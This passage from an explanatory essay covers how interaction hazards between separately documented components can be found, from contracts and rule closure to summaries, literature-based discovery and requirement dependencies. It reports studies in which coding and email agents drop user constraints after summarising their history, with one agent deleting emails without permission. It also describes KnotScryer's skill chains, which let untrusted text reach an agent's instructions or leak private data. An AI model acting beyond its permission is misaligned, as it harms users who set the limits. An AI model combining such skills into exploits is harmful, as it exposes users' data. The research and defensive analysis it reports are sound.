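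In another version, M accepts any input *i* between −2 and 2 and guarantees that *o* ≤ *i* ≤ 2*o* + 2. The first inequality keeps *o* at or below 0.2 if *i* is at most 0.2. The second keeps *o* at or above −1 if *i* is at least 0. Pacti therefore calculates that the two components work together for inputs between 0 and 0.2. Neither contract contains this restriction, so even a mechanical synthesis can produce a warning that appears in none of its sources.

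For the house, the damp controller's contract might include the assumption that someone is at home whenever the room is above 23 °C in winter. The heating's contract would guarantee 24 °C at 17:00 whether or not anyone is home. A reader or a program could then find the conflict, given a floor plan that shows both devices in the living room.

But the controller's designers may never have realised that they were assuming anything about who was at home. They would also have to treat warmth from any source as an input, even if they had only showers in mind. If they leave the assumption out, the contracts are still consistent with each other and the windows still open. Contracts make the hazard easier to find only if someone has already thought of the right assumption, though they do prompt engineers to look for it. A contract for the legs of Mars Polar Lander would have required the engineers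 to guarantee that no touchdown signal could occur before touchdown, or admit that they could not.

Feedback may also make the argument circular, for example if the heating's contract relies on the controller and the controller's contract relies on the heating. Ladkin's two boxes each output a zero if they receive one, so both satisfy their contracts even if neither ever outputs anything. Pacti does not combine two components that feed each other if the assumptions of both depend on what they receive. Other methods allow circular assumptions under stricter conditions.

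Researchers have begun to write contracts for AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit. A language model's behaviour is much harder to guarantee than a valve's, because the same request can produce different answers. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), calls adapting contracts to such agents an open challenge and finds no general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems.

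### Checking every combination

Without contracts, an engineer could try to examine every combination of components. A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and 3,921,225 groups of four. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take 825 hours, or about half a working year, and the groups of three would take about 15 working years.

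Computing the closure avoids most of this work because it starts from all the components at once and follows only the rules that apply. Spera's procedure counts the missing conditions for each rule. When the system gains a capability, the procedure lowers the count for every rule that requires it, and a rule applies when its count reaches zero. The number of steps is roughly *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of conditions in any rule. With 100 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three conditions, that is about 3,100 steps, which a computer completes almost instantly.

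The counters can also help with conditional warnings. Suppose the rule for opening the windows has three conditions: the heating, the damp controller, and the fact that they share a room. If a reader does not know the third, the rule's counter stops at one. A program can list every rule that is missing only one condition and test where each would lead if that condition held. Spera uses such a list to find capabilities that an agent could safely gain next, but a householder would want to check the entries that lead to a forbidden state.

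In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translates the model into Datalog, an established language for if-then rules. A program can then update the closure after a change to one component without recomputing it from scratch. It can also record which facts and rules led to each conclusion, so a person can check each step behind a warning.

Some other questions take a lot of computation to answer. An engineer might want a complete list of the minimal unsafe sets, meaning the unsafe combinations that become safe if they lose any one member. Suppose a vault has 20 locks, each of which opens with either of two keys that fit no other lock. The vault has only 40 keys, and 41 rules describe the whole arrangement, but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal sets of keys open it. Testing whether a particular set of keys opens the vault is easy, but a list of all the minimal sets would be too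 long to read.

Spera claims that even deciding whether a given set is minimal is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method. This appears to be a mistake. One can compute the closure of the set to confirm that it is unsafe, then compute it again with each member removed in turn to check that the rest is safe. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes 11 quick calculations. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because they can't reach anything that the nine-member subsets can't.

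### Where the rules come from

These calculations require a list of the rules. In Spera's smallest example, the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together lead to *f*, so anyone who has written it down has already documented the hazard. Computing the closure is more useful when each rule looks harmless and only the chain is dangerous, as with the rules in the three manuals in the house.

To connect such rules, a reader has to notice that the result of one is the condition of another. This is easy if the manuals for the heating and the damp controller both give the temperature in degrees. It is harder if the heating manual uses the phrase "full comfort by five o'clock" and the controller's manual uses "high thermal load", because the reader has to recognise that both describe a warm room. The reader also has to add rules from general knowledge, as with the two drug leaflets. A language model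 could plausibly help with both tasks, and a simple program could then compute the closure, but neither can supply a missing system-level fact.

Rules could also be learned from records of how the system has behaved. Spera used such records to find joint dependencies, but left open how many records are needed to learn the rules reliably. Records help least with rare hazards, because if a rule's conditions have never occurred together, no record shows what happens when they do.

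A missing rule can make the closure too small, so a dangerous system appears safe. If a synthesis omits the fact that the alarm ignores windows opened by the damp controller, even a correct calculation from it will not include the state in which the windows are open and the alarm is silent.

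## What a summary keeps and what it drops

Summaries often drop details like the alarm's exception. Someone who had to describe each device in one line might write that the heating warms its room for the evening, that the damp controller airs its room in winter, and that the alarm reports open windows when the house is empty. These are fair descriptions of the devices, but the first two leave out the two temperatures, which show that one device sets off the other. The third leaves out the exception, so it would reassure a reader who had begun to worry about the windows.

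### The compression argument

Someone summarising a manual has to decide which details matter, and if they have only that manual, they can judge only by what matters for that device. The owner of a damp controller would see 23 °C as a factory setting, and the manual gives no indication that another device might heat the room past it. Interaction hazards often depend on such details, including thresholds, timings, exceptions and side effects. This reasoning, called the compression argument, implies that a summary can be good by ordinary standards and still be useless for finding hazards between components.

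The two temperatures would have taken up only a few characters, but the summariser can't identify which settings to keep. A manual may contain hundreds of settings, any of which could matter in combination with some other device, and a summary that kept them all would be about as long as the manual.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove a version of this for AI agents, which summarise their own history when it outgrows what the model can read at once. In their setup, one party writes a message of limited length about some material. A question then arrives, and a second party has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that finding the shortest adequate message is the same problem as one-way communication, which computer scientists have long studied, so the known results carry over.

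Their example is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could contain just one package, which could be any package, so the summary must be enough to determine whether the project uses any given package. With *N* packages in use out of *U* possible ones, this takes at least *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. If there are about a million possible packages (2²⁰) and the project uses 1,024, the minimum is 10,240 bits, while a plain list takes 20,480. No summary could save more than half the space in this case, and the possible percentage saving shrinks as *U* grows.

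Checking two components for a hazardous interaction poses a similar problem. The hazard arises if something one component does sets off the other, but whoever summarises the first manual has not yet seen the second. The result applies only when any question might be asked, so a summary written for a known kind of question can be much shorter.

Language models may fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's summarising service a set of 15,000 items, with a note that all later questions would be about whether an item was in the set. Answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership, made far fewer errors using the same amount of space.

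### What language models leave out

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that summarise their work and then continue from the summary alone. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 269 user instructions from 44 real sessions with a coding agent. The next summary dropped 19 per cent of them. It dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

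Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the constraints because it can continue without them, though perhaps not correctly. Users' instructions differ from facts in a manual, but the alarm's exception also limits what the alarm does, and a summariser can explain the alarm's purpose without mentioning it.

Losses can accumulate when a model summarises its own summaries, because a later summary has no source from which to recover what an earlier one left out. In another of their experiments, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only once, at the start. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising instructions called for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus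 4.6 only 0.51, so part of the rise may reflect which models' runs lasted long enough to need thirty summaries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads). On average, the summaries retained 17 per cent of these instructions. This figure probably understates what the best current systems retain, because most of the models tested were small and many of the conversations were stitched together from shorter ones. GPT-5.4-mini retained between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. Retention also varied greatly with length. In one type of conversation, it was about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the text grew.

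When a summary drops an instruction, an agent may stop following it. An agent working in a simulated inbox had been told not to act without permission. It never deleted an email before its history was summarised, but afterwards it did so in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

Models do better on ordinary documents. According to *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), GPT-5's summaries contain about 90 per cent of the individual claims they should, though fewer when the document reaches 64,000 tokens. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares models with human writers on scientific papers. The human summaries are more informative by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third.

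Summaries that keep nine-tenths of the content on average can still omit the alarm's exception, and fine details seem to be the most likely to be dropped. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, asked models from 2024 for summaries that answered questions about recent novels. On questions of interpretation, the summaries covered 76 to 90 per cent of the main themes but only 11 to 27 per cent of the finest details. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap.

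Leaving out a condition can also make a summary false. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) uses the term "overgeneralization" for summaries whose conclusions are broader than those of the original text. The one-line description of the alarm overgeneralizes because it covers windows that the alarm ignores.

Omissions are hard to catch because a missing condition leaves no sentence to check against the source, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out. Its method changes one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method told them apart 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending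 on the model, against 64 per cent for the best competing method. After a correction for changes of wording alone, this fell to about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect the hazard has no reason to choose the alarm's exception.

### When to combine the documents

How much these losses matter depends on when the reader combines the documents. They can summarise each document and then combine the summaries, read all the documents together, or keep the originals and go back to them with questions.

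If the manuals are summarised first, the summaries may leave out the two temperatures before anyone compares them. *ReadingMachine* (2026) likewise criticises systems that summarise summaries for losing information early in the process. Reading the three manuals together avoids this, and they are short enough for any current model. Large collections are harder. *Oolong* (2025) tests whether models can combine information from all over a text, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, while GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4.

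Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, compared all three approaches. In their version of the third, the model does not receive the text itself. It writes short programs that pick out passages, and it can put questions about those passages to other language models. GPT-5 scored as follows, out of 100:

| What the answer depends on | Whole text at once | Running summaries | Questions to parts of the text |
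|---|---|---|---|
| A few files in a collection of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

Summaries did almost as well as questions when the answer lay in a few places. Reading everything at once did badly there, partly because some of the collections were too long for GPT-5. On pairs, the closest of the three to a search for interactions, both summaries and a single reading failed almost completely. The text had only 32,000 tokens, so length was not the main problem. When the models that answered the questions could pass on questions of their own, the score rose as high as 76.

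The test of pairs had only 20 questions, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the running summaries. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so the exact scores are less informative than the gap between the methods. A coding agent that had the original text in a file scored only 4.8, so access to the text was not enough to close that gap.

Other comparisons show smaller gains from going back to the text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.2 on Oolong's tasks with the full text in one pass, while two systems that query the text scored 64.4 and 71.8. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test with very long documents, the best system searched for relevant passages and scored 44.0 per cent with GPT-5.4, 6.7 points more than the same model with the text in one pass. But two other search systems with GPT-5.4 scored below the single pass. The models compared facts reasonably well once they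 had the right passages, but struggled to keep track of a set of candidates or to check that they had covered everything.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) combines the methods by bringing back passages from the source while a model merges partial summaries. Replacing the summaries entirely with source passages worked less well because the result could become too specific and miss the broader points.

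People summarise in advance partly to save money and time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that making a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with the model Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Without a summary made in advance, an agent would have to do this for every question.

A reader who goes back to the original manuals also needs a question, but it doesn't have to be about windows. For each condition that sets off a device, the reader can ask whether anything in another manual could bring it about. For the damp controller, the question is what else could warm the room above 23 °C, and the answer is in the heating manual. If each of 30 devices has one such condition, checking each condition against the other 29 manuals takes 870 questions, which is tedious for a person but feasible for a program.

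### Structured summaries

The same general question can guide the summaries themselves. A structured summary has fixed fields, such as inputs, outputs, side effects and assumptions, which the summariser has to fill in for every component. For the house it might look like this:

| Device | Input | Output | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Time of day | Room at 24 °C from 17:00 | Every day, even if nobody is home |
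| Damp controller | Room temperature | Opens windows above 23 °C | Only in winter |
| Alarm | Open windows, whether anyone is home | Warning | Ignores windows that the damp controller opened |

The table is only slightly longer than three sentences of prose, but it includes both temperatures and the exception. A program could match the heating's output with the controller's input. An extra field for the room would stay blank, showing the owner what to check.

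Wang and colleagues tested something similar. A small language model read each of the user's messages separately and copied any lasting instructions into a list, which the program attached to the ordinary summary. The list retained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, compared with 1 to 12 per cent for the summaries alone. Asking the summariser to look for such instructions helped much less, and retention stayed below 40 per cent in the hardest type of conversation. The separate list may not account for all of the improvement, because the small model also had much less text to read at a time.

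Structured summaries lose information too. The form's designer has to guess which kinds of detail will matter, and a detail with no field may be lost as completely as it would be in a prose summary.

### KnotScryer

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used structured summaries on a large scale. Their program, KnotScryer, looks for dangerous combinations of skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an AI agent's abilities. Marketplaces usually review skills one at a time, but an agent with two useful skills, one that reads private email and one that sends messages, could pass private text from the first to the second.

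KnotScryer extracts six kinds of information about each skill:

- **Inputs and outputs:** the type of data, how sensitive it is, where it comes from and where it becomes visible.
- **Effects:** side effects that matter for security, and whether they require authorisation.
- **Operations:** the main actions the skill offers, with their settings.
- **Exposure:** whether information reaches the agent, its workspace, lasting storage or the outside world.
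- **Trust boundaries:** where data passes between local, third-party and internet sources.
- **Evidence:** the file and passage behind each claim, with a confidence score.

The last of these lets a reader trace any claim back to the original. KnotScryer then links an output of one skill to an input of another if four conditions hold:

1. The second skill can use that type of data.
2. The agent can see the output.
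3. The agent can supply the input.
4. Evidence from the two skills supports the second and third conditions.

The program follows these links from private or untrusted data towards operations that a policy forbids, and stops wherever a skill cleans the data or asks for authorisation. The four policies cover leaks of private data, untrusted text that reaches the agent's instructions, unauthorised execution of code, and harmful changes to stored information. For each chain it finds, KnotScryer runs a simulation to check whether marked data would reach the end. A language model then judges whether one plausible task could connect all the steps.

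Li and colleagues applied KnotScryer to 13,598 skills that had passed the ClawHub marketplace's security review, and it found 612 chains. They tested every chain on isolated machines, with three agent programs and three language models. On average, 79.2 per cent of the attempts confirmed the danger. With the model GLM-5.1, the figure was 85.6 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for a method that matched broad risk labels and 18.2 per cent for one that matched types of data.

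The three percentages come from different sets of skills. KnotScryer's chains came from the full collection, while the coarser methods' candidates came from a smaller set of 1,062 popular skills. On that set, the coarser methods produced 829,462 and 1,047,207 candidates, far too many to test, so their percentages are based on random samples of 500 each. KnotScryer produced 13 on the same set, and all of them worked with at least one agent program. The choice of skills is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though 13 is a small number.

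The results for the popular skills also depended heavily on single fields in the summary. Removing the condition that the agent can see the output raised the number of candidates from 13 to 126, of which tests confirmed 40.0 per cent. Removing the condition that the agent can supply the input raised it to 103, of which tests confirmed 33.2 per cent. For example, one skill writes its results to a log that the agent never sees, so a summary that mentioned the results but not where they go would suggest a link that does not exist.

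All these percentages measure precision, the share of reported hazards that are real. Recall, the share of real hazards that a method reports, is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous combinations. KnotScryer appears to miss many real hazards. Forty per cent of 126 is about 50 working chains, but the program reported only 13 with all its conditions in place. The strict conditions removed many false alarms and apparently some real dangers too.

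Checking skills one at a time would have been of some use. In 522 of the 612 chains, a separate Cisco scanner had flagged at least one skill as unsafe, although it could not show where the chain led. In 84 chains it had rated every skill safe, and these are the clearest cases of interaction hazards.

KnotScryer's language model could confirm or downgrade a chain but not add one, and the program's designers had fixed the four policies in advance. KnotScryer's success therefore shows that structured summaries can reveal a dangerous combination when people have already specified the kind of danger, but not whether a language model could identify a new kind.

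The program also ignores skills that affect each other through shared files or other outside channels. The devices in the house interact in a similar way, since only the air in the room connects the heating to the damp controller. A search like KnotScryer's would find the open windows only if someone had listed a warm room as one of the heating's outputs.

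## Drawing conclusions that no document states

None of the 612 chains that KnotScryer found appears in any skill's documentation, although the program worked mainly from facts it had extracted from the skills' own files. A simple argument seems to rule this out. If a synthesis can only recombine stated facts, it can't warn of a danger that no document mentions. In full, the argument runs as follows:

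1. The writer of a synthesis uses nothing but the component documents.
2. A text that comes only from the documents can tell readers nothing that the documents do not already state.
3. No document states the interaction hazard.
4. The synthesis therefore cannot tell readers about the hazard.

The writer seldom uses only the documents, because people and language models also bring general knowledge. But the argument would fail even for a writer without general knowledge, because documents can together entail something that none of them states, as Pacti's two contracts did.

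Such a conclusion can be new to a reader even though it was implicit in the premises, because people do not know everything that follows from what they know. A defender of the argument could reply that it isn't really new, and in one sense this is correct, since a valid deduction never rules out a situation that the premises left open. But the rules of algebra were public long before someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). A householder who works out from three manuals and a floor plan that the windows will open at five o'clock has also learned something, and can act on it.

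The argument holds for a writer who only restates the sources, and for hazards that depend on a system-level fact nobody recorded. A summary can reveal other hazards if the writer combines the right facts and draws the right conclusion from them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known discovery made by combining documents is a treatment hypothesis for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers tighten until the blood supply fails. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis in 1986. He drew it entirely from other people's articles; he was not a physician and did no experiments on the condition.

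*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes Swanson's steps. He searched the articles on Raynaud's and came across a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and less flexible red blood cells. He then searched the literature on such blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these articles showed that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. The two groups of articles hardly ever cited each other, so specialists in one field had little reason to read the other.

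One literature connected fish oil (A) with the changes in the blood (B), and the other connected those changes with Raynaud's (C). Swanson inferred that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. The articles do not entail this, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the thick blood might be a result of the disease. As with the two drug leaflets, the reader has to add some physiology and can conclude only that fish oil *may* help. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this limit in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), where they aimed to point out a link that seemed worth investigating, not to "prove" it.

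Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon. They first reported their results in 1988 and published the full account a year later (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease did not benefit.

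Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for the method. The trial was small, and better circulation in the fingers doesn't show that thinner blood was the cause. Still, the conclusion Swanson drew from the two literatures turned out to be at least partly right.

Swanson and the neuroscientist Smalheiser, who joined the work later, described seven such cases in ten years. One concerned a possible danger of the painkiller indomethacin, which earlier studies had suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease. By following indirect links between the literatures on the drug and the disease, they found a reason to think that indomethacin could also worsen patients' thinking. They found no earlier report of this possibility, so they alerted neuroscientists to it. A synthesis can therefore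 produce a specific and plausible warning that none of its sources contains, though this one still needed testing.

Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists five forms that such undiscovered knowledge can take:

- a refutation or qualification of a hypothesis that its supporters have not seen
- a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more premises
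- several weak, independent tests that add up to strong evidence
- a solution to a similar problem in another field
- a correlation that nobody has noticed.

Most interaction hazards resemble the conclusion that no one has drawn, but the other forms matter too. For example, the alarm's exception for the damp controller is a qualification that someone who read only the first page of the alarm's manual would miss.

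### Too many possible connections

Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, to help with the search. The user chose two topics, and the program listed the words that occurred in article titles from both topics, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert then had to decide which shared words pointed to a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this took a high level of subject expertise. They also thought the number of unnoticed connections grew much faster than the literature.

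A later attempt to rank the connections automatically shows how hard it is to choose among them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked the list by number of shared links, and 1,512th when it used a more elaborate statistical measure. The full list contained Swanson's discovery, but a reader would probably have given up long before reaching it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most paths between concepts in a large network of knowledge are scientifically meaningless, and that only experiments can establish which connections are correct.

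### What language models have added

For a long time, researchers had no good way to score such programs. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, found that researchers nearly always tested a new program by checking whether it could rediscover Swanson's early findings. Bekhuis suggested choosing other established discoveries and giving the program only the literature from before a cutoff date. Recent work does this on a large scale. *BioDisco* (2025), for example, tests whether a group of GPT-4.1 agents can predict biomedical discoveries made after the cutoff. It also reports pairwise comparisons of hypotheses by a language model and ratings from nine researchers.

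*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to predict relationships that cannot be deduced from the existing literature. The system stores published findings as simple statements, such as "drug X prevents disease Y". One part of it tracks how the network of findings around two entities has grown over the years. A language model also reads 20 sentences about each entity, none of which mentions the other entity.

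The researchers trained the system on findings published up to 2020 and tested it on relationships that first appeared later. Averaged over the types of relationship, its recall was 60.7 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent for an earlier version without a language model. Its precision was lower, at 53.8 per cent compared with 60.2 per cent. The language model therefore helped the system find more of the rarer relationships, but also led to more predictions that the later literature did not confirm.

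Some of those unconfirmed predictions may be true but not yet discovered, so Besold and colleagues regard precision as ill-defined in this kind of test. They also had the system score hypotheses about ageing, and about 1.5 million passed its confidence threshold. After further filtering, experts picked three for laboratory tests, which supported two. This is a success, but the three were chosen more carefully than the rest, so the result doesn't show how accurate the other 1.5 million are.

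Another test removes the need to find the right documents. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two scientific papers and asked them to predict the main idea of a later paper that built on both. A language model then rated the similarity between the prediction and the real idea from 1 to 10. The small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, meaning its answers were on the right topic but missed the core contribution. The much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. In one example, the small model just summarised the two papers.

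He-Yueya and colleagues trained the small model on about 10,000 examples, rewarding it for predictions close to the real idea. It then scored about 35 per cent higher than Gemini 3 Pro, even in fields outside its training examples. A capable model that is simply given two documents may therefore not draw the best conclusion it could. But the score measures similarity to the published idea, so a different idea that was just as good would score badly. A hazard warning has to be true of the system, whether or not anyone has thought of it before.

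### Learning a hidden fact from training data

In the experiments so far, the models' makers wanted them to draw new conclusions. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, worried that models might do so unasked. They wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact if its developer removed the fact from the training data but left hints scattered across many documents.

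In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements about a place called "City 50337", each giving its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The place was Paris, but no statement named it. Afterwards, the model could often answer questions about which country the city was in or what people ate there, although the questions included no distances. In other tasks, models learned the bias of a coin from single flips, or the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The results were unreliable, especially for complicated functions, but better than chance in all five tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

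For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5. The model essentially failed on the hidden cities, the coins and a logic puzzle, but had some success with the functions.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions about distances at once, which probably explains why training leads the model towards that answer. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to work out the city while it reads. Treutlein and colleagues also did not let GPT-3.5 write out any reasoning before it answered. A person with a globe would draw a circle around each known city and see where the circles meet, which usually takes three distances. Current models can write out such a calculation or run a program to do it, so the 2024 failure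 is weak evidence about them.

Someone who asks for an overview of a few manuals normally puts them in the prompt, so the successes after training are not direct evidence about overviews either. But a model's general knowledge does come from training, and the model may need to combine that knowledge with the manuals to find a hazard. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a simple version of this. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including "Pangolin", which always answers in German, and "Axolotl", which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model sample answers in a prompt and asked it to name the chatbot.

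GPT-4o reliably recognised only Pangolin. After seeing Axolotl's answers, it was less likely to give the name Axolotl than before. These facts came from a few hundred short training examples, whereas a model has read about heat and open windows in many contexts, so it can probably apply everyday physics more easily. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a fact and still fail to use it when reading a document to which it is relevant.

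### Tests of inference across long documents

Researchers also test directly whether models can draw a conclusion from several documents in a prompt. Loong, a 2024 test, uses collections of academic papers, financial reports or legal cases, up to about 250,000 tokens long. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes its four kinds of question, which involve finding a fact in one document, comparing values, grouping evidence, or following a chain of reasoning across documents. The last kind is the closest to identifying an interaction hazard. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), even strong models get only modest average scores on Loong, and reasoning over many documents remains an open challenge.

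A model may answer a question that seems to require several documents by using only one passage or by remembering the answer from training. *WildTrace* (2026) guards against this by removing pieces of evidence in turn and rejecting any question that a reader could still answer from what remains. This check is very close to the definition of a hazard that the documents entail together but not separately, so tests of hazard-finding could use it too. For example, a model that can find the hazard without the heating manual did not find it by combining the manuals.

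A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *BRIDGE*, Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) marked the steps that lead to each answer in long scientific papers with tables and figures. They found weaknesses in how models gathered evidence and tied their answers to it that scoring only the final answer did not reveal. The steps matter as much as the answer in a hazard warning, because an owner who reads only that the windows may open still has to find out whether to change the heating, the damp controller or the alarm.

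All these tests give the model a question, but the householder with three manuals has not thought to ask about windows. Experiments that have models look directly for dangerous combinations of smart-home rules or agent skills are closer to the householder's situation.

### Dependencies between written requirements

Engineers have a related task in which nobody asks about a particular danger. A car system may have dozens or hundreds of written requirements, and its designers need to know which of them affect one another. Darif, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models*, built a program called LEREDD to find these dependencies. It goes through every pair of requirements and has GPT-5.4 either choose one of five labels or report no dependency:

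| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requires | Meeting one requirement is a precondition for meeting the other |
| Implements | A detailed requirement fulfils a more general one |
| Conflicts | Meeting one requirement restricts meeting the other |
| Details | One requirement adds detail about the same action under the same condition |
| Is similar | One requirement partly or wholly repeats the other |

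For each pair, LEREDD first finds the six most similar examples of each label in a collection of labelled pairs and adds them to the prompt. If the examples come from another system, it also adds passages from the specification. GPT-5.4 must explain its choice and rate its confidence from 0 to 5. The program accepts a dependency only if the confidence is 5.

The researchers tested LEREDD on 929 pairs from four car systems, one of them from General Motors. They scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Without examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 at recognising unrelated pairs but only 0.29 on the specific kinds of dependency. With similar examples from the same system, and without the rarest labels, the averages were 0.94 and 0.78. Examples helped far more than extra passages from the specification. In a separate comparison on smaller test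 sets, LEREDD averaged 0.88 overall, against 0.80 for an older language model trained for the task.

These scores are less certain than they look. The two people who labelled the three public systems often disagreed at first, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also started with the pairs whose wording was most alike, and for the parking system they labelled 200 of 1,225 possible pairs. The test therefore contains few requirements that depend on each other but sound unrelated. A hazard could easily lie in such a pair, for example "full comfort by five o'clock" in one manual and "high thermal load" in another.

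At General Motors, three experts largely agreed with LEREDD's labels. They reviewed all 76 pairs in which it found a dependency, but only 40 of the 590 in which it found none, so the review is better evidence about false alarms than about missed dependencies.

Finding a dependency also falls short of finding a hazard, because most dependencies are harmless, such as a braking function's need for brakes. Conflicts are the most likely to be dangerous, but only 16 of the 929 pairs were labeled as conflicts. LEREDD found six of the ten conflicts in the main test set for the headlight system.

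Correctly labelling a conflict is only the start of a hazard analysis. One headlight requirement limits the system to three alerts in ten minutes to avoid irritating the driver. Another requires an alert within five seconds of any malfunction. LEREDD's label identifies the conflict, but to describe a hazard, an engineer would still have to add that a fourth malfunction might occur within those ten minutes, find out which requirement takes priority, and ask what could happen if the driver never learned of the fault.

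Other hazards, such as the open windows, involve no conflict between requirements. LEREDD might well detect that the alarm's exception refers to the damp controller. But it examines only two requirements at a time, and finding this hazard requires considering three devices, a shared room and what a burglar could do.

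## Tests on smart-home rules and agent skills

The windows in the empty house open because three automation rules interact. Security researchers have collected many such combinations, first from smart homes and more recently from the skills that people install in AI agents. Each rule or skill looks harmless alone, so tests built on these combinations closely resemble the householder's problem of finding a danger that no manual mentions.

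### How rules interfere with one another

A smart-home rule has a trigger (the event that starts it), a condition that must also hold, and an action. In the rule "when the television comes on, if it is above 30 °C, open the window", the television coming on is the trigger and the heat is the condition. In *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) sort interactions into seven kinds, based on whether one rule's action affects another rule's trigger, condition or action. All the examples below are theirs except the one for an enabling condition.

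| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator race | Two rules give one device opposite commands | When the television comes on, one rule opens the window if it is hot and another closes it if it is raining |
| Goal conflict | Two rules work against each other through different devices | One rule turns on a heater while another opens the window because the room is dark |
| Covert triggering | One rule's action sets off another rule | A voice message turns on the television, which opens the window on a hot day |
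| Self-disabling | A rule sets off another rule that undoes its action | The air conditioner comes on, the energy meter passes a limit, and a second rule turns the air conditioner off |
| Loop triggering | Two rules keep setting each other off | Lights come on below 30 lux and go off above 50 lux, so they switch on and off continuously |
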